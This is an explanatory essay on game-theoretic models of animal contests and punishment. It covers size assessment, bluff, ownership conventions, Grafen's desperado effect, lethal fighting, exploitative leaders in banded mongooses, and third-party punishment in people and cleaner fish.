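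An animal can also learn during a single contest. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined two rams that butt heads in a series of rounds, without knowing at the start which is stronger. Winning the contest adds 10 to a ram's score. Losing a round subtracts 1 in the first round, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the rounds that follow. After each loss, the ram decides whether to leave.

If the stronger ram wins every round, the first round shows which ram is stronger, and the loser leaves at once. The loser also leaves at once if the stronger ram wins 95% of rounds. At 85% or 90%, rams stay until they lose the second round, and from 70% to 80% until they lose the third. Between equal rams, a lost round contains no information, and 28% leave after losing the first round while 72% carry on until they lose the fourth. A ram that loses all four has given up 15 for the chance of a prize worth 10. Real rams show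 a similar pattern. Maynard Smith and Parker cite Geist's evidence that when a strange Dall ram joins a group, its rank depends partly on horn size, and that only rams of about the same size fight over rank.

If animals can judge size by looking, they can settle many contests without any rounds, but they sometimes judge wrongly. In another of Maynard Smith and Parker's models, half the animals are large and half are small, and each estimates whether its opponent is larger, smaller or the same size. The estimate is right two times out of three, and an animal never mistakes a larger opponent for a smaller one, or the reverse.

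Attacking an opponent that looks smaller and yielding to one that looks larger is stable in this model over a wide range of injury costs. If a large animal always beats a small one, the range runs from about a fifth of the prize's value to eighteen times it. The choice is harder when the opponent looks equal. With V = 2 and C = 4, an animal should attack such an opponent half the time if its judgement is perfect, but only a fifth of the time if it makes these errors in judging size, because the opponent might really be larger, or might have mistaken the animal for a smaller one and be about to attack.

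Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that unreliable judgement makes fights more frequent. In this example, it does so only between unequal opponents, whose contests turn into fights 5% of the time instead of never. Between equals, the proportion of contests that become fights falls from 25% to 9%. Fights become rarer overall because the errors make animals more cautious.

#### Spiders and deer

Funnel-web spiders assess each other's weight when they fight over webs. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) describes how two spiders vibrate the web early in a contest, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter one then retreats. In experiments, gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can turn it into a winner. The lead doesn't make the spider stronger, so its opponent must be retreating because of the apparent difference in weight, rather than because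 it has been beaten.

Female funnel-web spiders of similar weight mostly answer escalation with escalation, like Retaliators. A much heavier female tends to go straight to threats and physical contact. A much lighter female tends to leave immediately if she is the visitor, but is more likely to fight back if she is the owner.

In some spiders, being heavier may hardly matter. In *Agonistic Interactions Between Female Bowl and Doily Spiders*, Hodge (1987) placed females on each other's webs, and owners won 37 of 54 contests. In the 34 contests between spiders of clearly different weight, the heavier one won 19, which is close to chance. The samples were small, however, and intruders won somewhat more often when they were heavier than the owner (41%) than when the two were about equal (25%).

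Red deer stags use a more tiring method, the roaring contest. Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon reported observations and experiments with recorded roars in 1979. According to Sridhar, who interviewed Clutton-Brock in 2016, they found that stags use these contests to assess each other's fighting ability when neither is obviously larger. In the contests Grewal and colleagues describe, the challenger roars slowly, the other stag answers faster, and the rate climbs until one retreats. If neither does, they walk side by side for a while and may then fight.

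Roaring uses the same chest muscles as fighting, so a stag that can keep roaring fast is probably also a good fighter. But a challenger can find out how fast its rival can roar only by roaring at a similar rate itself, which exhausts both. Stags may have to repeat these contests during the season because their strength changes. An older male that could beat a younger one at the start of the season may no longer be able to after weeks of guarding females with little time to eat.

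Later experiments used recorded roars to identify what stags listen for. Stags responded more strongly to roars with lower formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, which are lower in larger animals. *Do Red Deer Stags Use Roar Fundamental Frequency to Assess Rivals?* reports that changing the pitch in a subsequent experiment had no clear effect on how stags replied, approached or paid attention, although the number of stags was small. Stags evidently notice the cue to size in formants, but a stronger response to a loudspeaker does not show that they would retreat from a larger rival.

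Frequent wins by stronger animals don't prove that either rival assesses the other. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) describes staged contests between male damselflies in which the male with more fat won 86% of the time. Damselflies store fat internally, where rivals can't see it. The article proposes a model in which each male gives up after using a fixed proportion of his own reserves, so the leaner male always gives up first, although neither knows anything about the other. In contests longer than 500 seconds, the loser's remaining reserves explained 29% of the variation in length and the difference in strength explained 14%, but neither figure is high enough to settle whether the males assess each other.

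### Bluff

If animals retreat from opponents that look larger, an animal benefits from looking larger. Growing a mane or a ruff of hair may achieve this with fewer resources than growing a larger body. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a mutant that appears one size class larger than it is, in a population where the larger animal always wins a fight and C exceeds V.

A bluffer that behaves according to its true size always does better than an honest animal. It never gets into a serious fight, because any opponent it is willing to attack takes it for the larger animal and retreats. A bluffer that behaves according to its apparent size takes more risks, since it sometimes attacks a larger animal whose size it only appears to match. It still spreads if more than a third of contests are between equals. If no contests are between equals, it spreads only when C is more than about 2.4 times V.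 This bluffer does better when injuries are severe, because animals that think they are evenly matched then seldom attack.

Being able to see through a bluff is not always an advantage. Suppose that everyone else goes by appearances, and a mutant can see true size. The mutant gains when an opponent looks equal in size but isn't, and loses when an opponent is equal but looks different. The rest of the population settles that second kind of contest peacefully by appearance, while the mutant treats it as undecided and may end up in a fight. If both situations are equally common, the mutant spreads only when C is less than twice V. Bluff that animals could detect may therefore persist in species with dangerous weapons.

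Mantis shrimps bluff when they are weakest. They live in cavities in coral rubble and threaten intruders with their claw-like limbs. Shrimps that have just moulted cannot fight, but American Scientist reports that they threaten more often than others do and often drive away much stronger intruders.

The article explains this with a model in which a threat makes an animal more vulnerable if its opponent attacks anyway. In a stable population, the strongest and weakest residents threaten and those in between do not. The strongest threaten because they have little to fear from an attack, and the weakest because they have the most to gain, since they would lose to almost every intruder that a threat might scare off. Intruders cannot see whether a resident has recently moulted, and enough threats are genuine that ignoring them is dangerous.

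Male deer seem to have reached a limit on how much they can exaggerate their size. *Roaring High and Low* describes how red deer stags pull the larynx down towards the breastbone as they roar, which lengthens the vocal tract and makes them sound larger. Fallow bucks lengthen theirs by 52% on average, according to *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration*. But in both species, the call a male makes with his larynx fully lowered is an accurate guide to his size. If every male exaggerates as much as his body allows, listeners can still rank them correctly.

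Anatomy doesn't limit the faces of paper wasps in this way. Several queens may share a nest, and they differ in the black spots on their faces. According to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, queens with more spots, or spots with wavier edges, tend to be larger and rank higher. A little more black pigment can hardly take many resources to make, so why don't weak wasps all have impressive faces?

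In *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, Tibbetts and Dale (2004) tested whether wasps are more aggressive toward a wasp whose facial pattern misrepresents its strength. They painted some wasps' faces to make them look stronger or weaker, and painted others without changing the pattern. Wasps with altered patterns met more aggression from their opponents, but paint alone had no such effect.

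That left open whether opponents were reacting to the unusual face or to the mismatch between face and behaviour. Scientific American's *Paper Wasps Punish Phonies* describes a follow-up in which Tibbetts changed the two separately. Some wasps got stronger-looking faces, and some got a hormone that made them more aggressive. Each then spent two hours with an unaltered stranger while Tibbetts watched for one to mount and subdue the other. Any treatment that broke the usual link between face and fighting ability disrupted the wasps' interactions.

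The wasps with painted faces resemble Maynard Smith and Parker's more cautious bluffer, which looks strong but acts according to its real strength. In the model, such a bluffer always gains because nobody challenges it, but real wasps do challenge it, and its behaviour then reveals its real strength. For aggression to keep the signal honest, the extra aggression would have to lower a bluffer's reproductive success by more than its false face raises it, which the experiments did not measure. Some populations of the same species also vary very little in their facial patterns, so the spots can't be equally useful everywhere.

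## Ownership as a rule for settling contests, and fighters with little to lose

Animals can use size to settle contests because it usually predicts who would win a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a cue can settle contests even if it doesn't predict the winner. Their main example was the difference between an animal that already holds a territory and one that arrives later. An animal using the Bourgeois strategy escalates when it owns the disputed resource and gives way when it does not.

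Ownership usually makes some difference to what a contest is worth. An owner may have explored the territory, built a nest and settled its boundaries with the neighbours, and would lose all that by leaving. Maynard Smith and Parker suspected that every real difference between contestants has some effect on payoffs or strength, but they left these effects out to see whether ownership could settle contests without them.

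Suppose that every animal is equally often an owner and an intruder, and that a Bourgeois plays Hawk in the first role and Dove in the second. The payoffs to the animal on the left are then:

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V | (3V − C)/4 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 | V/4 |
| Bourgeois | (V − C)/4 | 3V/4 | V/2 |

Two Bourgeois never fight, because one owns the territory and the other leaves. Each wins half the time, for an average of V/2. A mutant Dove earns V/4 less, and a mutant Hawk earns (C − V)/4 less, so Bourgeois is an ESS when C exceeds V. With V = 2 and C = 4, a Bourgeois earns 1 on average against another Bourgeois, and either mutant earns 0.5.

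Bourgeois can also take over from the mixture of half Hawks and half Doves. A rare Bourgeois in that population averages 0.5, like everyone else, so at first the strategy can spread only by chance. Once Bourgeois begin to meet each other, they average 1 in those contests, and selection favours them.

The reverse rule, under which owners give way and intruders escalate, has the same payoffs with the roles exchanged, so it is stable under the same condition. When animals with different rules meet, both attack in half their contests, which lowers their average payoff to 0 in the example. Whichever rule is more common therefore does better. The payoffs do not favour owners, so the model does not explain why owners usually win in nature. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only two species in which intruders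 systematically displace owners, a social spider and, in captivity, a fish called the goldeye. Maynard Smith's explanation was that if intruders always won, animals would keep moving and none would have time to breed.

Two Retaliators avoid injury by competing peacefully for the prize, each holding back because the other would answer an attack. Two Bourgeois avoid it because the intruder gives way to the owner. Neither strategy can invade the other. A lone Bourgeois among Retaliators starts a fight whenever it is the owner, and a lone Retaliator among Bourgeois is drawn into one whenever it is the intruder. In both cases, the lone individual earns C/4 less on average than the residents.

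The cue still works only because owners would fight. If intruders leave as soon as they see an owner, nobody finds out which owners would have run away, and timid owners can spread by drift, as Doves do among Retaliators. With V = 2 and C = 4, attacking becomes worthwhile once fewer than two thirds of owners would fight. (The table avoids this problem because its intruders stay to display, and win half their contests against an owner that doesn't attack.)

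### Grafen's desperados

The stability of Bourgeois does not depend on how often an animal gets to be an owner. When C exceeds V, an intruder does better to leave than to fight an owner, even if it is never an owner itself. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, accepted this algebra but objected that it treats V and C as fixed, when both depend on what the rest of the population does.

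Respect for ownership raises V, because the winner will keep the territory for a long time. It also lowers C, because an animal that retreats may never get a territory and so has little to lose by fighting. But Bourgeois is stable only when V is below C.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that only males with territories breed, that each leaves ten sons on average, and that the population stays the same size. Then only one son in ten can become an owner. A male without a territory who keeps retreating has a one-in-ten chance of having ten sons, so he can expect one. If he fights an owner to the death, he gets ten sons by winning and none by losing. Compared with retreating, he gains nine sons if he wins and loses one if he is killed, so V is 9 and C is 1, even though the loser dies. An even fight gives him five sons on average, and he should attack whenever his chance of winning is better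 than one in ten. For respect for ownership to be stable between equal fighters, owners would have to leave fewer than two sons each.

Grafen called this the "desperado effect". It requires that territories last for some time, that animals need a territory to breed, and that vacancies are rare. As vacancies become rarer, C falls towards zero and the condition for Bourgeois becomes impossible to meet. Maynard Smith and Price had already found that Hawk does best when a male's entire reproductive success depends on one fight. Grafen added that a peaceful rule can itself put animals in that position by permanently excluding some of them from territories.

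Even if owners are better fighters than intruders, an intruder with no other prospects should ignore ownership and attack, because a small chance of winning is better than almost no chance of breeding. An owner therefore has to fight for its territory and cannot keep it just by showing that it would probably win.

The argument extends to any cue that puts some animals permanently on the losing side, which Grafen called a divisive asymmetry. Adult size is one, because the smallest animal loses every contest that size decides. If only winners breed, that animal has no reason to accept the result. Age is different if older animals win, since a young animal that avoids injury will later be old enough to win. A rule that favoured the young would fail, because old animals would gain nothing by waiting.

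In Grafen's account, owners often win because intruders are mostly collecting information and because the better fighters end up holding the territories. An animal looking for a vacancy has to approach territories to find out whether anyone is there, and leaves when an owner appears. It may also test several owners to find the weakest. An observer would record many brief visits that end with the intruder leaving, and perhaps one serious fight, and might conclude that intruders respect ownership.

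This matters for the claim that game theory explains restraint. Grafen pointed out that the simplest games predict far more fighting than would be good for the population, with contestants losing as much as winning is worth. That is true of pure waiting contests, but Hawks and Doves with harmless displays lose half as much when V = 2 and C = 4. Bourgeois had seemed to do much better because it settles contests at no loss. If it fails for long-term territories, animals will again lose by fighting over them, roughly in proportion to the number without a territory.

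Grafen accepted that Bourgeois can survive when a single contest matters little. Male lions may settle disputes over a female in heat this way, because there will be other females. Speckled wood butterflies defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor. These patches move or vanish within hours while new ones appear, so a butterfly that gives way can soon find another.

### Fighting that makes room for the patient

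Like respect for ownership, constant fighting may undermine itself, because fights kill rivals and leave more vacant territories for each survivor. Kokko and colleagues built a model that includes this feedback. Each owner produces one offspring per unit of time. The rest of the population, called floaters, take over territories whose owners have died and also visit occupied ones. If an owner and a visiting floater are both willing to fight, each is equally likely to win, and the loser dies with a fixed probability. The number of floaters depends on the births and deaths that result from the population's behaviour.

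One of the paper's examples assumes that a tenth of owners and a tenth of floaters die per unit of time from causes other than fighting, that a floater visits five occupied territories in that time, and that 40% of losers die. If floaters always respect ownership, there are nine floaters per territory, each with a one-in-ten chance of ever owning one. These floaters are Grafen's desperados, and a mutant that attacked owners would do much better. If everyone fights, there are fewer than half as many floaters as territories, and a floater that refused to fight and waited for a vacancy would have a 70% chance of getting one. Fighting is still slightly better at these values, but if more than about 41% of losers died, some floaters would do better to wait.

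This balance usually leads to what Kokko and colleagues call partial respect, in which owners always defend their territories and floaters challenge them only some of the time. Owners and floaters behave differently because fewer floaters survive when more of them fight. That makes waiting more attractive to a floater, but it makes a territory more valuable to its owner, since fewer challengers are left to threaten it. Partial respect explains why intruders approach owners at all, which they would have no reason to do if they always gave way.

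Kokko and colleagues then drew 1,000 random sets of values and started each population with everyone fighting. The population kept fighting in 398 cases, evolved full or partial respect for owners in 592, and evolved the reverse rule in only 10. In those 10, owners died from other causes at an average of 44 times the rate of floaters. The reverse rule is often stable in this model, but populations that start out fighting over everything seldom evolve it.

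The figure of 592 is a poor guide to how common respect is in nature. The draws spread owners' death rates evenly between 0 and 1, so in half of them an owner would leave fewer than two offspring even if nobody ever attacked it. Grafen's argument is weakest under those conditions. For long-lived owners with many offspring, the model's results often match his argument.

Adding differences in strength to the model makes floaters more cautious. In one example, strong animals made up 94% of owners but only 48% of floaters, because they had won territories and kept them. Floaters then challenged owners in about 23% of encounters, compared with about 40% when all animals were equally strong. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a species has a rule about ownership only by watching who wins fights. They would also need to know how often intruders decline to fight, and many studies leave those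 cases out. Kokko and colleagues cite a study of a cichlid fish that excluded the 95% of encounters in which the intruder retreated without a fight.

### The speckled wood butterfly

The best-known test of Bourgeois used the speckled wood butterfly, a species for which even Grafen thought the strategy might work. Nick Davies watched speckled woods near Oxford in the summer of 1976 and published the results in 1978 with the subtitle "the resident always wins". In *Revisiting Davies 1978*, an interview with Sridhar (2018), Davies recalls that the idea came from watching wagtails and that he had not yet heard of Maynard Smith and Parker's theory.

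A male speckled wood butterfly perches in a patch of sunlight and waits for females. When another male flies down from the canopy, the two spiral upwards together for a few seconds, and then the intruder leaves. When Davies netted the owners, a new male settled in the empty patch every time, so the owners had been keeping others out. He then released the original owners. The newcomers won every time, even though they had been there only a few minutes and Davies had expected the original owners to drive them out.

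Being netted might have weakened the original owners, so Davies also released some into empty patches, which they quickly reoccupied. He then tried to create contests in which both males were owners by slipping a second male into an occupied patch unnoticed, but managed this only five times. When the two males discovered each other, they fought much harder than usual. Theorists were delighted, because Bourgeois predicts this when both contestants are in the owner's role.

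Later work did not support this reading. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting over sunspots. The encounters averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days and became shorter afterwards. Those first encounters are long for contests supposedly decided by who arrived first. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior*, reports that two later studies found the opposite of Davies's result: owners that left for a while could take their patch back from a newcomer.

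One proposed explanation was that a male warms up in a sunspot and might cool down in a net, and that the warmer male wins regardless of any ownership rule. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ruled this out with experiments on two populations, and also rejected ownership as an arbitrary cue. Their results suggested that naturally more aggressive males accumulate as owners and that winning makes them more likely to win again. Kokko and colleagues think this also fits their model, as a case where males don't respect ownership and the better fighters hold the territories.

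Leimar and McNamara describe a cage experiment in which males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests over it. A sunspot is worth having. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* (2007), Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues let virgin females choose between an owner and a non-owner in a large enclosure, and owners got about twice as many matings.

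The marks that researchers use to tell butterflies apart may affect which male wins. According to *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*, speckled woods marked with a red spot won more often than those marked with a green one. Davies marked his males with several colours and says he should have checked for this. But colour can't easily explain the reversals, because a male kept the same spots when he lost his patch.

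Takeuchi questions whether these are contests. Butterflies have no weapons, and there is little evidence that a male can tell another male from a female in flight. Each may be chasing what he takes for a possible mate, and the one who gives up first leaves the patch to the other. If so, C has no clear meaning, and observations of the speckled wood can't test a theory about the danger of fighting. Takeuchi adds that in several species, males that have occupied a territory longer also chase for longer. That could explain the long fights between two established owners, but not why a newcomer who had been there for a few minutes beat a male who had been there for hours.

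Davies now thinks he accepted the arbitrary rule too quickly, and that owners usually differ from intruders in fighting ability. He still believes that intruders left so readily because a sunspot was not worth a long fight when another would soon be free. He compares the males in the canopy, most of which eventually got a sunspot, to passengers waiting for seats on a bus. This part of the explanation needs no convention about ownership and is consistent with Grafen's argument.

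Great tits behave more as Davies had first expected his butterflies to. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, John Krebs removed pairs from their territories and released them after other pairs had moved in. Their contests with the replacements were longer than usual and more likely to involve physical fighting. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win. A few extra hours should make no difference under a simple rule that the current owner wins, but they should matter if a territory becomes more valuable to a bird as the bird gets to know it.

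### When the future is worth less than the prize

Grafen's intruders are one example of animals that fight because they have little to lose. Suppose the loser of a fight dies, and an animal that walks away can expect F offspring later in life. Then C equals F, and an even fight is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than F offspring.

*The evolution of fatal fighting* (Enquist and Leimar, 1990) develops this idea in a model where contestants learn about each other's strength as they fight, and the fight ends when one gives up or dies. The value of the prize relative to the value of the future is an important influence on how dangerously animals fight. Leimar and McNamara report that a version of the model fits contests between male bowl and doily spiders, including whether they end in a lethal injury or a retreat. These males fight over females' webs, which are hard to find.

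Honeybee queens are an extreme case because at most one of the newly emerged queens can inherit the colony, so a queen that retreats gains nothing. They fight to the death even though they are probably sisters or half-sisters. Males of the parasitic wasp *Anastatus disparis* live only five to eight days, and *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* suggests that one mating can therefore be a large part of a male's lifetime reproduction. In *Effect of variation in objective resource value on extreme male combat*, about 70% of males competing for a virgin female were injured within three hours, and 35% severely. Males fought less fiercely over mated females.

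Comparisons between species leave open whether some other difference explains the violence. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* avoids this problem by comparing males of one species, a roundworm that breeds inside insects. A few worms invade an insect, whose body can feed several generations and up to 300,000 offspring. A founding male that kills his few rivals may have all the founding females to himself. Males born later inside the insect face so many rivals that killing one gains them little. When researchers put two males of the same type together, one killed the other in more than half of the founding-type pairs but in hardly any of the later-type pairs. But the two types also develop differently, so the experiment does not show that a male judges his prospects and acts on them.

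Leimar and McNamara conclude that an animal's future prospects, rather than the threat of retaliation, determine when fights are dangerous. But the two explanations are closely connected, because retaliation deters only an opponent with future prospects to lose. A Hawk's disadvantage among Retaliators is C/2, so if the Hawk has little future and C is close to zero, it loses almost nothing even when they fight back every time.

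### Leaders who start fights and followers who die in them

C can also be low for an animal with plenty to lose if others do the fighting. *Exploitative leaders incite intergroup warfare in a social mammal* (Johnstone and colleagues, 2020) adapts the Hawk-Dove game to groups whose leaders decide whether to fight. A leader is more likely to escalate if it gets an unusually large share of the gains or bears an unusually small share of the risk.

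Suppose V is 2 and C is 4 for a typical member, but the leader runs only a quarter of the usual risk. The leader's C is then 1, which is less than V, so the leader should always escalate. When two such groups meet, each leader gains 0.5 on average while a typical member loses 1. Retaliation hardly discourages the leader, who makes the decision, because the expected loss from retaliation, C/2, is only 0.5 for the leader, compared with 2 for a typical member.

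Johnstone and colleagues tested the idea on banded mongooses in Uganda. Females lead their groups into battles with neighbours and mate with rival males during the fighting, while their own males suffer most of the harm. The females can gain from these matings, as *Adjustment of costly extra-group paternity according to inbreeding risk* reports that pups with fathers from another group were heavier when they first left the den and more likely to survive to 90 days. Johnstone told the University of Cambridge that deaths from battles between groups are about as common in banded mongooses as in lions, chimpanzees and humans.

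In that model, followers have to fight when the leader decides to. Sankey, Hunt and colleagues let them hold back in *Leaders of war*. They simulated 200 groups, each with one leader and initially 19 followers, over 20,000 rounds. Each animal inherited a tendency to choose war if it became leader, and separate levels of fighting effort as leader and as follower. The group with the greater total effort won, but the animals that tried hardest were the most likely to die.

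Some populations evolved "exploitative" leaders, who started wars and let their followers do most of the fighting. This happened when groups met often and few animals moved between them, so that a group of willing fighters could outcompete its neighbours. When groups were very large or migration was frequent, followers did better by leaving the fighting to others, and "heroic" leaders made up for it by fighting hard themselves.

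Groups with reluctant followers were also more peaceful, since even a leader with little to lose can't win a war alone. Across the simulations, leaders' readiness to fight rose and fell almost exactly with followers' effort. Much of this was because deadlier wars discouraged both, but leaders still became less aggressive when Sankey and colleagues held the danger of war constant and made followers less willing in other ways.

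But followers can't always refuse. A banded mongoose that leaves its group risks being eaten by a predator, so it may be safer in the battle. Sankey and colleagues suggest that courts martial for cowardice similarly kept aggression higher in the First World War by punishing soldiers who held back.

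## Punishment by third parties, and the effect of reputation

A court martial punishes soldiers who run away, although the judges lost nothing by it. Animals that take no part in a contest can also harm one of the contestants afterwards. If enough animals do this to aggressors, even a victim that cannot defend itself may be safe.

An attack on such a victim wins the whole prize, V, instead of the V/2 that the attacker would average by displaying. Suppose that m bystanders are nearby, that each notices the attack with probability q, and that each one that notices imposes a loss f on the attacker. The attack does not pay if

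mqf > V/2.

With V = 2, five bystanders are enough to deter an attacker if each notices half of all attacks and imposes a loss of 0.5 when it does. Together they lower the attacker's payoff by 1.25 on average, while attacking a victim that gives way gains it only 1 more than sharing. The victim's strength makes no difference because it doesn't have to fight back. With C = 4, a victim that would lose four fights out of five would lose 2.8 on average by doing so. If victims do fight back, fewer bystanders are needed. An attacker that wins nine fights in ten then gains only 0.4 more by attacking than by sharing, so two of these bystanders would deter it.

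Punishers can also target the offender alone, which is harder for animals that merely stop cooperating. In *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems*, Sripada (2005) gives the example of ten players who each cooperate only as long as all the others do. If one defects, the other nine stop cooperating, which harms them as well as the defector.

### Who pays for the punishment

Punishing uses energy and may provoke retaliation, as *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* points out. If a punisher loses k each time it punishes, a bystander that stays out avoids that loss and is just as well protected. In the example, five punishers could protect a group of any size, as long as they were near enough to every attack, and the other members would be protected without punishing anyone.

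Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good for this reason, and animals that benefit from it without contributing are called second-order free riders. (A first-order free rider is one that cheats.) Second-order free riders displace punishers just as Doves displace Retaliators when staying ready to fight reduces fitness. Selection against punishers is weak while attacks are rare, since each punisher loses only qk per nearby attack. But when too few punishers remain, attacks become profitable again, and the survivors have more attacks to punish.

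In a small group, a punisher may gain enough from the resulting peace to make up for what it loses by punishing. Suppose that one punisher is enough to protect a group, that peace is worth B to every member over its life, and that a punisher loses K. An animal does better as a punisher only if nobody else in its group is one. If groups form at random, the share of punishers in the population settles where the chance that nobody else in the group punishes is K/B. If K/B is 1/4, half the population are punishers in groups of three, but only 13% are in groups of eleven. More than a fifth of the larger groups then have no punisher. This agrees with a result that Henrich and Boyd attribute to Boyd and Richerson: punishment that benefits the punisher can spread at first, but cannot exceed a modest frequency.

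### Punishing those who don't punish

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published that result in 1992, in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. They also found that punishment can stay common in their model when "moralistic" individuals cooperate, punish those who don't, and punish those who fail to punish.

Applied to attacks, the rule works as follows. A bystander that notices an attack and does nothing saves k. If m others each notice its failure with probability q and impose a loss f, it loses mqf on average, so it should punish whenever

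mqf > k.

With the numbers used above, a bystander that does nothing loses 1.25, so it does better to punish as long as punishing reduces its payoff by less than that. The same rule covers animals that fail to punish a non-punisher, so the model doesn't need an endless series of separate rules.

If nobody ever attacks, nobody finds out who would have failed to punish, and such animals can spread by drift. Occasional attacks by mistake prevent this. Each one reveals some of the non-punishers, who then lose more than they saved. (Among Retaliators, accidental attacks that led to full fights had the opposite effect when C exceeded V.)

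If an animal loses h by obeying a rule and mqf by disobeying it, it should obey whenever mqf exceeds h. This is true whether or not the rule helps anybody. Five moralistic neighbours could enforce a rule against attacking, under which a potential attacker loses 1. They could equally enforce a rule that weak animals must hand over their food without resisting, or that everyone must join in attacks on a neighbouring group, provided that an animal loses less than 1.25 by obeying. Boyd and Richerson's title refers to such rules as "anything else". Their model explains how a group can keep a custom, but not why the custom should be peaceful.

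Moralists also have difficulty becoming established. A lone moralist in a population of attackers has to punish everybody, and nobody punishes those who don't help. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a later model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles (2010) that deals with this problem. Individuals signal that they are willing to punish, act only if enough others signal too, and share the losses from punishing. A lone punisher then loses little more than it takes to signal.

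*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) uses reputation instead of a separate rule about non-punishers. In its model, pairs of strangers meet once, and one of them can give up c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. The punishing strategy helps after receiving help, otherwise helps partners with a good reputation, and punishes those with a bad one. Anyone who helps a habitual defector when the rule calls for punishment gets a bad reputation and also becomes a target.

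This identifies free riders only while there are defectors for them to help. Without defectors, people who help everybody keep their good reputation and can spread by drift. The stable population is therefore a mixture of punishers and defectors. If b is five times c, three quarters of the population reciprocate even without punishment, and punishment raises that share. It also raises the average payoff, provided that help is valuable enough and punishment does enough harm relative to the payoff the punisher gives up. But Sasaki and Uchida assume an infinite population in which everyone knows everyone else's reputation and nobody judges wrongly, and these assumptions are unrealistic for a small group of animals.

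### Experiments with people

In the usual laboratory experiment, each member of a small group can put money into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. The members can then pay to reduce each other's earnings. People pay to punish those who gave little, and contributions often rise as a result. But *Winners don’t punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) reports that only one earlier experiment had found that punishment raised average earnings. In the others, the costs of punishment had equalled or exceeded the gains from cooperation.

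Dreber and colleagues tested punishment within pairs by having 104 people from colleges around Boston play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, another followed with probability 0.75, so a game lasted four rounds on average. A player could cooperate, paying 1 unit to give the other player 2 or 3, or defect, taking 1 unit from the other player. In half the sessions, players could also pay 1 unit to make the other player lose 4. Each unit was worth ten cents.

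| Benefit of cooperation | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Share of moves that were punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

The option to punish raised cooperation but did not significantly change average payoffs, because the losses from punishment roughly offset the gains from extra cooperation. When the benefit is 2, each act of cooperation creates 1 unit and each punishment destroys 5. The extra cooperation added about 0.31 units per move, and the punishments destroyed about 0.38. When the benefit is 3, the extra cooperation added about 0.33 units per move, and the punishments destroyed about 0.29.

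Players who punished more earned less. In the sessions with a benefit of 2, the five highest earners never punished. In one game, a player responded to a defection by punishing four times in a row while the opponent kept defecting, and the two players finished with −10 and −9.

Dreber and colleagues checked whether the top earners had just been lucky enough to meet cooperative partners by looking at how players responded to a defection. Players who punished it tended to earn less. The high earners tended to defect in return, as tit-for-tat does, which was a way to retaliate without reducing their own payoff. The experiment is therefore evidence against a costly form of retaliation when a cheaper one is available. It is weaker evidence about bystanders, because every punisher was also a player in the game, and often the victim.

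Four rounds may also be too few for punishment to raise average earnings. Most of the cost comes while people are still learning that others will punish, whereas the benefit lasts as long as they go on cooperating. With a benefit of 2 and the same level of cooperation, the option to punish would have raised the group's average earnings if punishments had made up less than about 6% of moves, instead of 7.6%. Dreber and colleagues accepted that longer games might have a different result. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared groups that played for 10 rounds with groups that played for 50, and found that the option to punish raised average earnings in the longer games.

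How much punishment a group needs also depends on what the punishment is for. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* distinguishes punishment that lowers a free rider's fitness relative to the punisher's from punishment that gets the free rider to cooperate. Punishment meant only to bring about cooperation can stop as soon as the free rider changes its behaviour. If free riders can't learn, punishment has to continue until they have left fewer offspring than everyone else.

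A more serious objection is that people sometimes punish cooperators. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the common-pool experiment with 1,120 people in 16 cities around the world. Groups of four played ten rounds, and each unit a member spent on punishment took three from the person punished. In some cities, people punished almost only those who had contributed less than the punisher. In others, they punished high contributors as much as low ones, and the option to punish did little or nothing to increase cooperation. Punishment of high contributors was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion.

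Some misdirected punishment may be revenge by people who had been punished earlier and guessed who was responsible. Whatever the motive, it makes attacks harder for bystanders to deter. If peaceful animals also lose g on average through such punishment, attackers lose only mqf − g more than peaceful animals do, and this smaller difference has to exceed V/2.

### Cleaner fish

In cleaner fish, a bystander can gain directly by punishing. A male and a smaller female often clean the same client fish together. If the female bites the client, it may leave, and the male loses his meal. He often responds by chasing her, even though she bit the client and not him.

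Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2010), in *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish*, tested whether chasing changes the female's behavior. They gave eight pairs plastic plates like those in the learning experiment, with prawn as the preferred food and fish flake as the alternative. When a fish ate prawn, they removed the plate and offered it again 60 seconds later. Males chased females more often when the female had caused the plate to be removed. Chased females ate less prawn at the second presentation and more flake relative to prawn, and the males got more to eat.

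When a partition kept the male from chasing, females ate prawn as readily as before, and the males got no more food. Losing the plate alone was therefore not enough to change the female's behaviour. With eight pairs, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a reduction in prawn-eating as consistent as the one after chases would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

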